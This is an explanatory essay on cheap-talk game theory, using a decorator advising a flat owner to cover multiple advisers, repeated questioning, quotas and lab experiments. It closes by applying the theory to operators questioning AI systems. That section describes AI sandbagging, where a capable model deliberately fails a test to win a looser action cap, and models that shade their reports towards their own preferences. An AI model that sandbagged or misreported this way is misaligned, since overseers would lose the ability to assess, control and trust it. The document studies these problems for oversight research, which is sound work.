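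In theory, separate reports can achieve much more. Suppose the decorator and the plasterer each write down a number without seeing the other's, and the owner books the lower one. If the plasterer writes the truth, the decorator can't raise the booking and doesn't want to lower it. Both therefore tell the truth, and the owner's expected loss is zero. If they speak in turn, the owner can't get his expected loss below 0.0308, the loss from one report by the decorator alone.

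But the arrangement depends on both experts knowing the state exactly. If each can be off by a few hours, their numbers will usually differ even when both are honest. The owner's best estimate is then somewhere between the two, and either expert can push it up by exaggerating. Even without errors, the owner has to assume whenever they disagree that the lower number is correct, and nothing in the reports supports this.

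Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, avoids the problem of conflicting reports when the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the owner also has to order paint. The decorator wants him to stay away too long but doesn't care how much paint he buys, while the paint merchant wants to sell him too much paint but doesn't care how long he is away. If both know the job, the owner can ask the decorator how much paint to buy and the merchant how long to stay away. Neither gains by lying, however biased they are.

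The method also works if each expert has a stake in both decisions. With quadratic losses, the owner asks each expert to report along a direction perpendicular to her bias. The owner's preferred decision is then also the closest to the expert's ideal among those she can bring about. This requires only that the two biases point along different lines. The two reports can't contradict each other because they concern different things.

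Full disclosure is still fragile here. Long jobs tend to need more paint, so if the merchant's estimate of the days is uncertain, the owner should also take the decorator's paint figure into account. The decorator can then lengthen the stay by slightly overstating the paint. The range of possible jobs can also cause trouble, because if the reports describe a ten-day job that needs a single tin, the owner knows that somebody has lied but not who. Finally, the equilibrium rules out a lie by one expert alone but doesn't stop the two from trading favours, which they could easily do because each controls the figure that the other cares about.

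### How many people can replace a mediator

With one informant, a mediator can sometimes achieve outcomes that no conversation can. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* draws on earlier work on protocols that tolerate cheating to give the number of informants at which this advantage disappears. With at least three informants, the players can use private messages to reach any outcome they could have reached with a mediator. Two informants are enough if the players also have a punishment strategy to use against anyone who departs from the protocol.

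A third informant matters because the owner can then follow the majority, which no informant can change alone. Suppose three tradespeople all know the job and want to reproduce the mediator's plan at a bias of 1/5, which falsely recommends two nights for one long job in sixteen. They step outside, and each calls out a number from 0 to 15 at the same moment. They agree to recommend two nights if the job is long and the sum is a multiple of sixteen. Each then gives the owner the recommendation privately, and he follows the majority. Nobody can rig the draw alone, and the owner learns only the recommendation.

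With two informants there is no majority, so if their recommendations differ, the owner can't tell which one has cheated. He needs a response that would deter either one from cheating.

Here he would do better to ask the three tradespeople separately how long the job will take and book whatever number at least two of them give. No single tradesperson could change the booking by lying, and he would learn the exact length. Both procedures fail if two of the three collude. The research behind these results also covers colluding groups up to a certain size, provided there are enough other players.

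## Asking the same informant about many cases

The owner could compare answers when he had three tradespeople to ask. If he has only the decorator but owns many flats, he can compare her reports across flats and use what she says about one to decide how to treat her report about the next.

Kivinen and Kuzmics study a yes-or-no question of this kind. In the owner's case, each flat needs one coat of paint or two. The owner gets 1 if he orders the right number and 0 if he doesn't. The decorator gets 1 whenever the owner orders two, needed or not. Suppose each flat has a one-in-three chance of needing two coats, independently of the others.

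For a single flat, talk is useless. She would always say "two", so he ignores her and orders one coat. He is right two times in three, and she never gets a second coat. If she told the truth and he believed her, he would always be right and she would get a second coat in one flat out of three, so both would gain.

### The threat to stop listening

Suppose the owner finds out after each job whether the flat needed a second coat. He believes the decorator until he catches her in a lie, and from then on he ignores her. Let δ be the probability, after each flat, that there will be another. She can then expect δ/(1 − δ) more flats. A lie about a one-coat flat gains her one second coat now and costs her the honest second coats in a third of the later flats. She tells the truth if

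⅓ × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 3/4, or that she expects at least three more flats. If he catches only a fraction d of her lies, she must expect 3/d more flats, which is six if he catches half of them and thirty if he catches one in ten.

The threat is much stronger in the original problem, where the owner books nights and the decorator wants one more than the job needs. If he believes exact reports, she loses one squared day per flat by being honest, which is the most a lie could gain her. If he stopped listening, she would lose a further 8.3 squared days on average in every later flat. A chance of about 11 per cent that there will be another flat is enough to keep her honest.

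It matters whether the two know which flat is last. If they do, in the yes-or-no problem she would lie about the last flat, so he would ignore her there. She would then have nothing to lose by lying about the flat before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier flat. The booking problem is different because its last flat has two equilibria. They can use the three-day report if she has been honest so far, and babble otherwise. Babbling would leave her worse off by 5.25 squared days, so she can be fully honest about every flat but the last.

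### Letting a draw decide the punishment

A decorator who expects nine more flats would gain one second coat by lying but lose three honest ones. The threat of losing his trust is therefore three times as large as it needs to be. After a lie, the two could use a public random draw that ends his trust with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets them carry on as before. Her expected loss would then be one second coat, equal to her gain from lying.

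The smaller punishment is useful if she makes honest mistakes. Suppose she misjudges one in twenty of the one-coat flats and says "two". He can't tell a mistake from a lie, so he has to punish both. If every false report ended his trust, it would last 30 flats on average, supposing the work went on that long. With the draw it would last 90, and a 1/3 chance of losing his trust after a false report is still just enough to deter her from lying.

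He could get nearly the same result without a draw by ignoring her for the next four flats, which would make her lose 1.03 second coats. Kivinen and Kuzmics use a 1991 result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin to make the general point that patient players can alternate between plans in a fixed pattern over time instead of choosing between them at random. So public randomisation is mostly a convenience here, for averaging over ways of continuing and adjusting the size of a punishment. In a conversation about one flat, alternation can't replace the draw because there are no later cases.

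### Whether to draw the checks before or after the report

Once a flat has two coats, the owner can't see whether one would have been enough. Suppose an inspector can tell from a scraping, but the owner can afford to have only one flat in five inspected, chosen by a public draw.

If the draw comes before her report, the decorator knows which flats the inspector will visit and is honest about those. She says "two" for all the others, since nobody will find out, so the owner ignores what she says about them. If the draw comes after her report, each flat has a one-in-five chance of being inspected, and she can be honest about all of them.

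| Inspection of one flat in five | Owner is right | Second coats per flat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0 |
| Announced before she reports | 73% | 0.07 |
| Drawn after she reports | 100% | 0.33 |

Under either kind of inspection, she must expect at least fifteen more flats to have a reason to be honest. When inspections are announced, he is sure to catch a lie about an inspected flat, but she has little to lose because he believes her about only one flat in five. When inspections are drawn after she reports, he catches only one lie in five, but she risks his trust in every later flat. Drawing them afterwards therefore keeps her honest for five times as many flats, with the same number of inspections and the same patience.

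A later draw can also depend on what she said. She has no reason to say "one" falsely, so he only needs to include flats for which she says "two". One flat in fifteen then gets an inspection instead of one in five, and the deterrent is the same.

The owner should make the draw in public. If the decorator is always honest, inspections cost money and never uncover anything, so after a private draw the owner would be tempted to claim that no inspection was required. If the draw is public, the decorator can see when he skips a required inspection, and she can respond by no longer being honest.

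### Punishments that both would rather cancel

All these arrangements rely on a punishment that both parties would rather call off once the informant has lied. A public draw doesn't solve this, because both hope it selects forgiveness and can agree to ignore it if it doesn't.

Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for "weakly renegotiation-proof" equilibria, in which the players never reach a point where both would prefer to switch to what the same plan prescribes at some other point. The owner must then get at least as much while punishing the decorator as when all goes well. If he is always right when all goes well, the only punishment that gives him as much is to go on believing honest reports. But if he always believes her, she can say "two" about every flat, so this doesn't punish her.

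Patient players can achieve the receiver's best payoff in an ordinary equilibrium, but neither that payoff nor any payoff close to it survives renegotiation. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove this for all games in which the players have some conflict of interest and the receiver has a single best action in each state, which differs from state to state.

The efficient outcomes that do survive, meaning those that no other outcome improves on for both, are compromises. In the yes-or-no example, the limiting case works like this:

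1. Normally, the owner follows the decorator's report three times in four. Otherwise he orders two coats whatever she said. He is right in five flats out of six, and she gets a second coat in half of them.
2. After a lie, he follows her report only half the time for a while, and otherwise orders one coat. If she is honest, he is still right in five flats out of six. She gets a second coat in at most half of the flats, even if she says "two" about all of them.

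He loses nothing by punishing her, because he wasn't making full use of her reports anyway. He therefore has no reason to forgive her early. He also has to keep granting the unneeded second coats he conceded. If he stops, she punishes him by exaggerating some of the time while he takes her at her word. When the players are patient, the efficient outcomes that can be sustained are those in which he is right more than two-thirds but less than five-sixths of the time.

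The random draw that decides whether he follows her report or concedes the second coat should again come after she has spoken. She then has a one-in-four chance of a second coat even if she says "one", so a lie gains her only three-quarters of a coat on average. If the draw came first, a lie in a flat where he was going to follow her report would gain her a whole coat.

In the booking problem, the compromise is for the owner to add a fixed amount to every honest report. The results of Kivinen and Kuzmics imply that with a bias of one day, this amount must be slightly more than 0.31 days, or about seven and a half hours. If the decorator lies, he punishes her by refusing for a while to book more than about 8.6 nights. His expected loss is about 0.001, compared with 0.0300 for the best conversation about a single flat. Even as the bias grows without limit, his loss rises only to 0.0169, about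 a fifth of his loss under babbling. Renegotiation rules out his best outcome, but he still gains far more from many cases than from many rounds.

Kivinen and Kuzmics assume for simplicity that each player can see the other's whole strategy after each case. They show that their main result still holds if the players see only the state, the message and the action. The compromise in the yes-or-no game, which relies on private randomising, then survives only if reopening the agreement has some small cost. In both versions, the receiver must eventually learn the truth about each case.

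### Quotas, which need no feedback

If the owner never learns how many coats a flat needed, he can still limit how often the decorator says "two". *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) studies a general version of this limit. People report on many independent cases at once, and each person must report each state as often as it is expected to occur. A fixed rule then makes the decisions as if the reports were true. If the rule is efficient for the people reporting, there is an equilibrium in which the share of cases they lie about shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows.

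Suppose the owner has twelve flats, and the decorator inspects them all before she reports. She has to name exactly four as needing two coats. She gets four second coats whichever flats she names, so she has no reason to lie. But if five flats need two coats, she has to leave one out, and if only three do, she has to add one.

| Number of flats | Number she must name | Wrong orders |
|---|---|---|
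| 3 | 1 | 20% |
| 12 | 4 | 11% |
| 120 | 40 | 3.4% |
| 1,200 | 400 | 1.1% |

Without her help he would be wrong 33 per cent of the time. The errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of flats, the rate that Jackson and Sonnenschein give as a general bound.

The owner doesn't have to commit to following the list. With twelve flats, a flat she names has an 84 per cent chance of needing two coats, and a flat she leaves out has an 8 per cent chance, so he does best to order as she says. If she names more or fewer than four, he can treat the list as uninformative. The quota is then an ordinary cheap-talk equilibrium in which the twelve flats count as one case.

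The weakness is that she would be just as happy to name four flats at random, whereas in the booking problem she strictly prefers the truth. Suppose one flat needs two days and another needs six, and she must use each of these reports once. Honest reports leave each booking one day shorter than she wants, for a total loss of 2 squared days. Swapping them would lose her 9 on the first flat and 25 on the second. She would like longer bookings everywhere, but the quota fixes the total, so she can only choose which flats get the long ones.

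Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, show that with enough cases, quotas can implement a decision rule if and only if no reshuffling of the decisions among the states would raise the informed party's total payoff. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a sender who chooses what information to supply, and puts the quota on the receiver's actions instead of on the reports. It finds that quotas remain the best rule even when the receiver is unsure what the sender wants.

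When the cases don't match the quota, the sender may lie more often than she has to. Suppose the decorator must use each of the reports "two", "four", "six" and "eight" days once, but the jobs need four, six, eight and eight. If she tells only one lie, reporting an eight-day job as two days, her total loss is 52 squared days. If she reports the jobs in order as two, four, six and eight, she tells three lies but her loss is only 28. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies" and put a limit on it. If a doctor must prescribe three medicines to 200 patients in fixed proportions, at most 10 per cent of the patients can expect the wrong one. The *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the original paper's bound on the number of lies, which was too tight, but confirmed that the share of lies vanishes.

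Adding cases does not make up for a wrong quota. If half of the flats need two coats and the owner allows only a third, at least one order in six will be wrong however many flats he has. Small errors in the quota do little damage, though. Ball and Kattwinkel show that if the quota for one of the three medicines is one percentage point too low, fewer than 2 per cent of a large number of patients get the wrong medicine. The owner therefore needs to know how often flats need two coats, but not which ones did.

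### How a quota distorts the last reports

Jackson and Sonnenschein also let the cases arrive one at a time. Someone who has used up a report can't make it again. Suppose the decorator inspects and reports on the twelve flats in turn, tells the truth for as long as the quota allows, and the owner always orders as she says. The expected number of wrong orders is about 1.3, the same as with a single list, but they fall towards the end. The first four orders are certain to be right. The eighth is wrong 6 per cent of the time, the tenth 21 per cent and the twelfth 49 per cent. By then the owner would do better to ignore her, since her earlier reports have already determined what she must say.

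If he is free to ignore her, the arrangement fails. He would order one coat for the twelfth flat whatever she said, so she would gain nothing by saving a "two" for it. She would use it by the eleventh flat, needed or not, so he would ignore her there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier flat, back to the first, as it did when both knew which flat was the last. A quota on reports made one at a time therefore works only if the owner commits in advance to following them. If he can't, he should order no paint until she has seen all twelve flats and given him the whole list.

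## Whether people and language models behave as the theory says

The decorator's single report and her conversation with a draw both work only if she and the owner expect the same equilibrium, and babbling is always a possible equilibrium. The conversation requires them to agree on more, because it also depends on what they expect after a stop.

### Why theory cannot pick the equilibrium

In other games, theorists often discard implausible equilibria by limiting what players may believe after an unexpected move. This doesn't work for cheap talk, because a babbling sender can use every available message at random, so no message is unexpected (see the survey of theory and experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017). Sobel and Crawford favoured the most informative equilibrium, partly because both players prefer it before the state is known and partly because this makes it stand out. Only evidence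 can settle whether it does stand out to people.

Joseph Farrell proposed a test based on ordinary language. The receiver should believe a claim that the equilibrium doesn't provide for if the types it names, and no others, would gain from his believing it. At a bias of 1/10, this test rules out babbling, under which the owner books five nights. If the decorator said "more than 5⅓ days" and he believed her, he would book about 7.7. A decorator with a job of exactly 5⅓ days wants 6⅓ nights, halfway between the two bookings, so those with longer jobs would gain from the claim and those with shorter jobs would not.

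The test also rules out the best single report. After the report "more than three days", the owner books six and a half nights. If he believed the claim "more than 6⅓ days", he would book about 8.2, and again only decorators with jobs of that length would gain. Neither of the single-report equilibria at this bias passes the test, so the owner and decorator can't use it to choose between them.

### A receiver who can always ask again

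In Farrell's test, the receiver acts after one message. Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, let the receiver ask another question the next day. They call an equilibrium durable if it meets two conditions. First, after any of its messages, further questions must not lead some of the remaining types to separate themselves credibly from the others. Second, no group of types may have a credible objection to the equilibrium that would itself survive further questions. A claim that names a single type always survives, because it leaves the receiver nothing to ask, so one can check single types first and then larger groups.

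One of their examples has three equally likely states:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Action D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, state 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Receiver, state 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sender, state 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Receiver, state 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Sender, state 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Receiver, state 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | −1 |

If the receiver listens only once, the sender can tell him whether the state is 3. He takes C if it is and D if it isn't, which gives him 3.67 on average and her 1.67. If he can't stop asking, he will follow "1 or 2" with "which?", and she will tell him, because she then gets 4 instead of 2. But a sender in state 3 would now also say "1 or 2", since A or B gives her 3 and C gives her only 1. The informative equilibrium therefore no longer exists, and the receiver takes C without learning anything. His payoff falls to 3 and hers to 1.

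The decorator's conversation has the same weakness, because it works only if she doesn't expect a second question after a stop.

Further questions can also help the receiver. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's games, four types reveal themselves, although three of them would rather hide behind a vague claim. That claim fails if the receiver can ask again, because two of the three would then break away from the third to get a response that the fourth type also wants. (With the payoffs printed in the paper, the receiver would do better to guess a type than to give the intended responses, but small changes repair the example.)

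### What a receiver can guarantee himself

Iakovlev (*Adversarial Elicitation*, 2026) asks how much a receiver can be sure of getting in the worst equilibrium in which the sender uses more than one message. The sender wants the highest possible action whatever the state. The receiver announces a rule for responding to messages and a probability that the rule will bind him. When it doesn't bind him, he takes whatever action seems best after hearing the message.

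A rule that always binds can raise the receiver's payoff if the sender cooperates. Suppose an auditor gives a bank a score between 0 and 1. The bank has high standards with probability 0.4, and its payoff is the square root of its score. The auditor's payoff is the score if standards are high and one minus the score if they are low. Without information, the auditor gives a score of 0 and expects a payoff of 0.6. Under the best binding rule, a bank that reports low standards gets a score of 1/9, and a bank that reports high standards gets 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Either report gives the bank an expected payoff of 1/3, and if the bank is honest, the auditor expects 0.667.

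But the bank does no better by being honest than by reporting at random, and if it reports at random, the auditor gets no more than 0.6. Iakovlev proves that neither a rule that always binds nor complete freedom to respond can guarantee the receiver more than he would get without communication.

Partial commitment can reverse the meaning of messages. Suppose the decorator wants the owner away for as long as possible, and the job takes either no time or ten days. Half the time, the owner is bound by a rule to book no nights away if she says "short" and ten if she says "long". Otherwise he is free to choose. If her message carried no information about the job, his free choice would be the same after either word, so she would always say "long". She will use both messages only if "short" gets her ten more nights than "long" when he is free, to make up for the ten fewer when he is bound. This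 can happen only if he takes "short" to mean ten days and "long" to mean no time. In the only equilibrium with two messages, she therefore reveals the job's length exactly, but with the words reversed.

In this example, the owner loses a lot to get the information, because he books exactly the wrong number of nights whenever the rule binds him. He can reduce the loss by binding himself more often. If the rule binds 99 times in 100, its two bookings need to differ by only about two and a half hours to balance a difference of ten nights the one time it doesn't bind. He can then keep the rule close to the best binding one. Iakovlev shows that with two states, a receiver whose action responds to every change in his belief can guarantee himself a payoff as close as he likes to the best that commitment allows. With three or more states, the guaranteed payoff usually falls short of that, because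 a rule with an honest equilibrium may also have a less informative one.

The guarantee doesn't cover a sender who says the same thing whatever the state. In the owner's example, she could always say "long", and no choice of commitment would prevent it. Iakovlev excludes this by assumption, citing laboratory evidence that people avoid it.

### Students who reveal too much

That evidence comes from *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003). The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer drew a state from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender saw it and either sent one of these numbers or had the computer pick at random from a set of them. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the state, and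 the sender earned most if the receiver's number was d above it. Cai and Wang set d at 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Two subjects met at most once, so nobody could build a reputation. After each round, both saw the state, the message, the receiver's number and the payoffs.

The table compares the results with the predictions of the most informative equilibrium, and each cell gives the prediction first. At d = 4, the only equilibrium is babbling.

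| d | Rounds of play by a pair | Correlation of state and message | Correlation of message and action | Correlation of state and action | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 | 110.0, 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | 580 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 | 71.6, 65.8 |

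As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when the conflict was larger. But when d was 1.2 or more, they revealed more than any equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication. It persisted when they gave senders unreliable information about the state, and they found no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds.

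The receivers benefited little from the extra information. At d = 1.2 and d = 2, messages followed the state more closely than in equilibrium, but the receivers' actions followed it less closely. At d = 4, the receivers earned 65.8 points on average, but could have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5.

The messages were still useful. When senders at d = 4 said "5", the state was 1 in 44 per cent of cases and 5 in 29 per cent, and it averaged 3.25. Based on the frequencies that Cai and Wang report, a receiver who answered "5" with 3 would have earned about 80 points on average, and one who chose 5 about 70. The messages were hard to interpret because some senders told the truth and others named the action they wanted. Some receivers believed the message, while others subtracted d from it. Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of their subjects to types like these,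 which differ in how many steps ahead they think.

Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish two explanations for overcommunication. People may dislike lying, or they may start from the truth and reason only a few steps away from it. In a longer conversation, a sender who dislikes lying will answer a second question honestly whatever the odds of the draw, but one who reasons only a few steps may exaggerate more with practice.

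Later experiments agree with the general pattern. In Taiwan, Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found overcommunication with five states, but behaviour was closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three. In a review of 25 years of experiments, *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) finds support for the prediction that information falls as interests diverge, but little or none for the prediction that senders report intervals. The decorator's conversation is built from such intervals, so this is evidence against people talking that way unprompted.

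People also seem reluctant to play equilibria that depend on implausible beliefs about unexpected messages. Lai, Lim and Wang tested advice from two senders about a decision with two dimensions, as when the owner could ask the decorator about paint and the merchant about days. Subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium less often when it relied on such beliefs.

### Language models as biased advisers

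In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested language models as senders in the uniform-quadratic model. Each prompt gave the language model the state to six decimal places, the bias and both payoff rules, and asked for a single message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Some prompts were neutral, some told the language model to maximise its own payoff, and some stressed honesty. Each combination used the same 200 states. The researchers first registered a plan for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and more prompts, and collected 39,569 messages in all.

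They measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full disclosure. The averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its messages.

| Bias b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
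| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically took the state, added the bias and reported the sum. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows this can subtract the bias and recover the state. Telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

When told the number of intervals, the reasoning models named a correct equilibrium interval in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. To test whether the models were working out the cuts between intervals, the researchers also gave them a number of intervals too large for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of messages, but no other model did so in more than 2 per cent. The other reasoning models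 may have been following the hint or recalling a well-known formula.

These figures needed a correction. The benchmark's receiver is a statistical program that estimates the state from each message. The version in the registered plan misread messages that named intervals, and treated GPT-5.5's seven-interval reports as nearly uninformative. The researchers therefore also checked the text of the messages, and the difference between the two groups of models is based on that check.

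The results are weak evidence that the models would be honest when honesty is against their interest. The program learns what a model's messages mean from the messages themselves, so a constant exaggeration gains the sender nothing. At a bias of 0.12, a sender who reveals everything loses 0.0144 and one who reports the equilibrium intervals loses 0.0496, so full revelation was also better for the sender. A sender facing a receiver who always subtracts b could do better by adding 2b, but only until the receiver noticed. The models received no feedback between messages, so they had no chance to discover this. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. They also cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in which senders that learned by trial and error inside the game revealed less as the bias grew.

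### What honest senders do to the case for a draw

The students in Cai and Wang's experiment and the language models sent only one message about each state, so neither study tests a conversation with a public random draw. But if senders reveal more than equilibrium allows, a draw that sometimes stops them may deprive the receiver of information.

Suppose the decorator has a bias of 1/10 and reports like the language models. The owner can ask her for a number, subtract one day and lose nothing. If he takes her number at face value, he loses only about 0.01. If he uses the conversation with a draw instead, he loses 0.0300 however honest she is, because after a stop he has to act on a coarse answer.

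The draw helps only if the two would otherwise adjust to each other until they did no better than the best single report, which has a loss of 0.0308. Suppose the owner must choose between asking for a number and using the draw before he knows whether this will happen, and that his bookings will end up fitting her answers either way. If she stays fully revealing, asking for a number leaves him with no loss. He should therefore choose the draw, which has a loss of 0.0300, only if he thinks the chance of full adjustment is above 0.0300/0.0308, or about 97 per cent. At a bias of 1/5, where the draw helps more, the threshold is about 93 per cent.

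A sender who likes to tell the truth might also accidentally undo the effect of the draw. After a stop, she might volunteer that the job takes less than four days, and a trusting owner would book accordingly. This does no harm if every decorator is like her, but more calculating decorators would start to exaggerate their first answer.

The laboratory results also suggest that the draw may destroy less than these figures imply. The figures assume that the owner knows how to interpret the decorator's numbers, but the receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment did not know how to interpret their senders' messages. At d = 4, senders gave receivers information that, in theory, they should never have had, yet receivers earned 5.8 points a round less than if they had ignored the messages.

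## What the results imply for questioning AI systems repeatedly

An AI system that advises its operator can be in the decorator's position. It has examined something the operator hasn't, its answers aren't binding, and training may have given it preferences the operator doesn't share. Economists and computer scientists have begun to apply the theory of communication to this situation, but none of the work described here studies a public random draw that takes place between two answers from the same system. The protocol later in this section is therefore an inference from the theory.

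### What researchers have applied to AI

The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists cheap talk, verifiable disclosure, persuasion and delegation as tools for working out what a strategic AI would choose to reveal. It poses questions and offers no results. One question is whether people who know an AI is trying to deceive them could get more information from it by limiting the form of its messages, as the owner does when he accepts only "less" or "more". The agenda also notes that, unlike in most economic models, trainers can change an AI's preferences in response to what it has done.

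Whether cheap talk is the right framework depends on who can commit. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that it is, because a language model usually answers after it has seen the relevant facts and can't bind itself to a verified rule for answering. Other researchers assume that the operator or the developer can commit, and they reach more hopeful results.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study an operator who knows neither what the AI prefers nor what it can do. He first commits to how he will reward or restrict each action after each possible report. The AI then reports, receives some further private information and acts. They prove a revelation principle for this setting, so the operator loses nothing by asking for one truthful report and recommending actions that the AI is willing to take. Further rounds add nothing because he has committed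 in advance, as the decorator's mediator did.

In their model, an AI can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond its capability. In one of their examples, which uses the uniform-quadratic payoffs, the AI can take any action up to its capability c, and its bias b depends on c. The operator tests the AI and then caps its actions. If he knew b, he would set the cap at 1 − b.

Suppose the bias is 0.4c − 0.1, so that more capable systems are more biased. The operator would like a cap of 0.78 for a system with c = 0.8 and 0.70 for one with c = 1. But the stronger system could then get the looser cap by deliberately doing badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The test is therefore useless, and the operator can do no better than set one cap for every system, at about 0.75 if all capabilities from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely. If the bias is 0.5 − 0.4c instead, the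 best cap is 0.80 for the weaker system and 0.90 for the stronger one. Sandbagging would only lower the stronger system's cap, so the operator does as well as if he had known its capability from the start.

Bergemann and colleagues call their framework static. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends it to many periods. The AI's private information can change between periods, and the operator commits to a rule that depends on the whole history. The operator then needs only a truthful report in each period. With this kind of commitment, repeating a question adds nothing unless the AI has learned something new. In one of Tian's examples, the distortion from the AI's private information shrinks by a constant factor each period, because the AI's initial information predicts less and less about later periods.

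Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study many rounds of private talk between one user and several AIs. Each developer commits to a rule for how its AI will converse before anyone sees the facts of the case, as a developer does by releasing a model with fixed parameters. The user learns the rules, talks to the AIs and then acts. Because the developers commit in advance, this is persuasion rather than cheap talk.

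Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the developers' preferences is close to the user's. In one example, a doctor consults several AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Every AI favours good treatment but leans towards its sponsor's drug, and these leanings cancel out in the average. Suppose the average differs from the user's preferences by at most ε, and any one AI could tell the user enough to find her best action. Then, in every equilibrium, her payoff is within 2ε of what she would get with a perfectly aligned AI.

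In the proof, one developer hypothetically switches to the rule of a perfectly aligned AI. The user would then learn her best action, whichever developer switches. In equilibrium no developer gains from the switch, so their weighted average payoff doesn't rise. That average is nearly the user's own payoff, so she can't gain much either, which means she was already almost as well off as she would be with the aligned AI. The guarantee comes from competition and commitment. It doesn't require many rounds, because an AI could tell her everything in one round if messages can be long enough.

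*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, also treats the developer as the strategic party. An evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for sampling test tasks. The developer then chooses which model to build before the tasks are drawn at random. If the evaluator published the tasks themselves, the developer would prepare only for those. When it can't predict them, it does best to prepare for every task it thinks might come up. This serves society well if the tasks the developer expects match those that matter in use.

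Each round of testing reveals some of the evaluator's tasks. With k tasks a round out of F, the bound on society's loss after t rounds is kt/(kt + F) of its maximum. For 400 tasks, this reaches 20 per cent after 100 rounds with one task a round, and 89 per cent with 32. Using fewer tasks a round reveals them more slowly but makes the scores noisier. The evaluator can also keep correcting gaps in the test. If each correction replaces a tenth of the sampling distribution, the bound levels off at about 2 per cent with one task a round and 44 per cent with 32. Truong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions for language models. They caution that evaluators can't always measure what developers believe.

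As in the decorator's conversation, the draw comes after the informed party has committed to something. But the evaluator depends on keeping secret which tasks it has, and repeated use gradually reveals them. The decorator and the owner both know the odds of their draw, and each draw is independent of earlier ones, so repeating the procedure with new jobs reveals no secret.

### A protocol with two questions

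Suppose a company uses a model to plan computing jobs. A job needs between 0 and 100 hours on a shared cluster, with every length equally likely. The model has inspected the job and the operator hasn't. The model behaves as if it preferred 10 hours more than the job needs, and both parties' losses are the square of the distance from what they want. This is the uniform-quadratic model with a bias of 1/10, and the theory suggests the following protocol:

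1. Before the model sees the job, the operator publishes the two questions, the booking for each answer, the 5/9 chance of a second question, and the future public random number that will decide whether he asks it.
2. The model inspects the job and says whether it needs less or more than 20 hours. The operator's software logs the answer and locks the entry. After "less", he books 10 hours and the exchange ends.
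3. After "more", the operator waits for the public number and shows it to the model.
4. If the number means "stop", he books 60 hours and closes the session for good.
5. If it means "go on", the model says whether the job needs less or more than 40 hours, and he books 30 or 70. He treats a refusal to answer as "more".
6. He makes the booking at once and asks nothing else.

The coarse question comes before the random draw for the same reasons as with the decorator. The gain over a single report is as small as it was for the owner, and even a modest failure of one condition can cancel it.

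### Asking again after a stop

After a stop, the decorator and the owner both remember that their talk is over, so if he asks again, she can answer with babble. An operator questioning a language model can avoid this by saving the transcript up to the first answer, loading it into a fresh copy, adding a line claiming that the draw came up "go on", and asking the second question. Nothing in the copy's transcript shows that the real draw came up "stop", so the copy answers as it would have if the draw had really been "go on".

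The operator wants the second answer as much as the owner did, and may re-run the draw to get it. If the model has adjusted to this, for instance through training on many earlier exchanges, it will answer as if the second question were certain, and the draw will lose its value. Occasional re-runs do less harm, as with the owner's occasional lapses.

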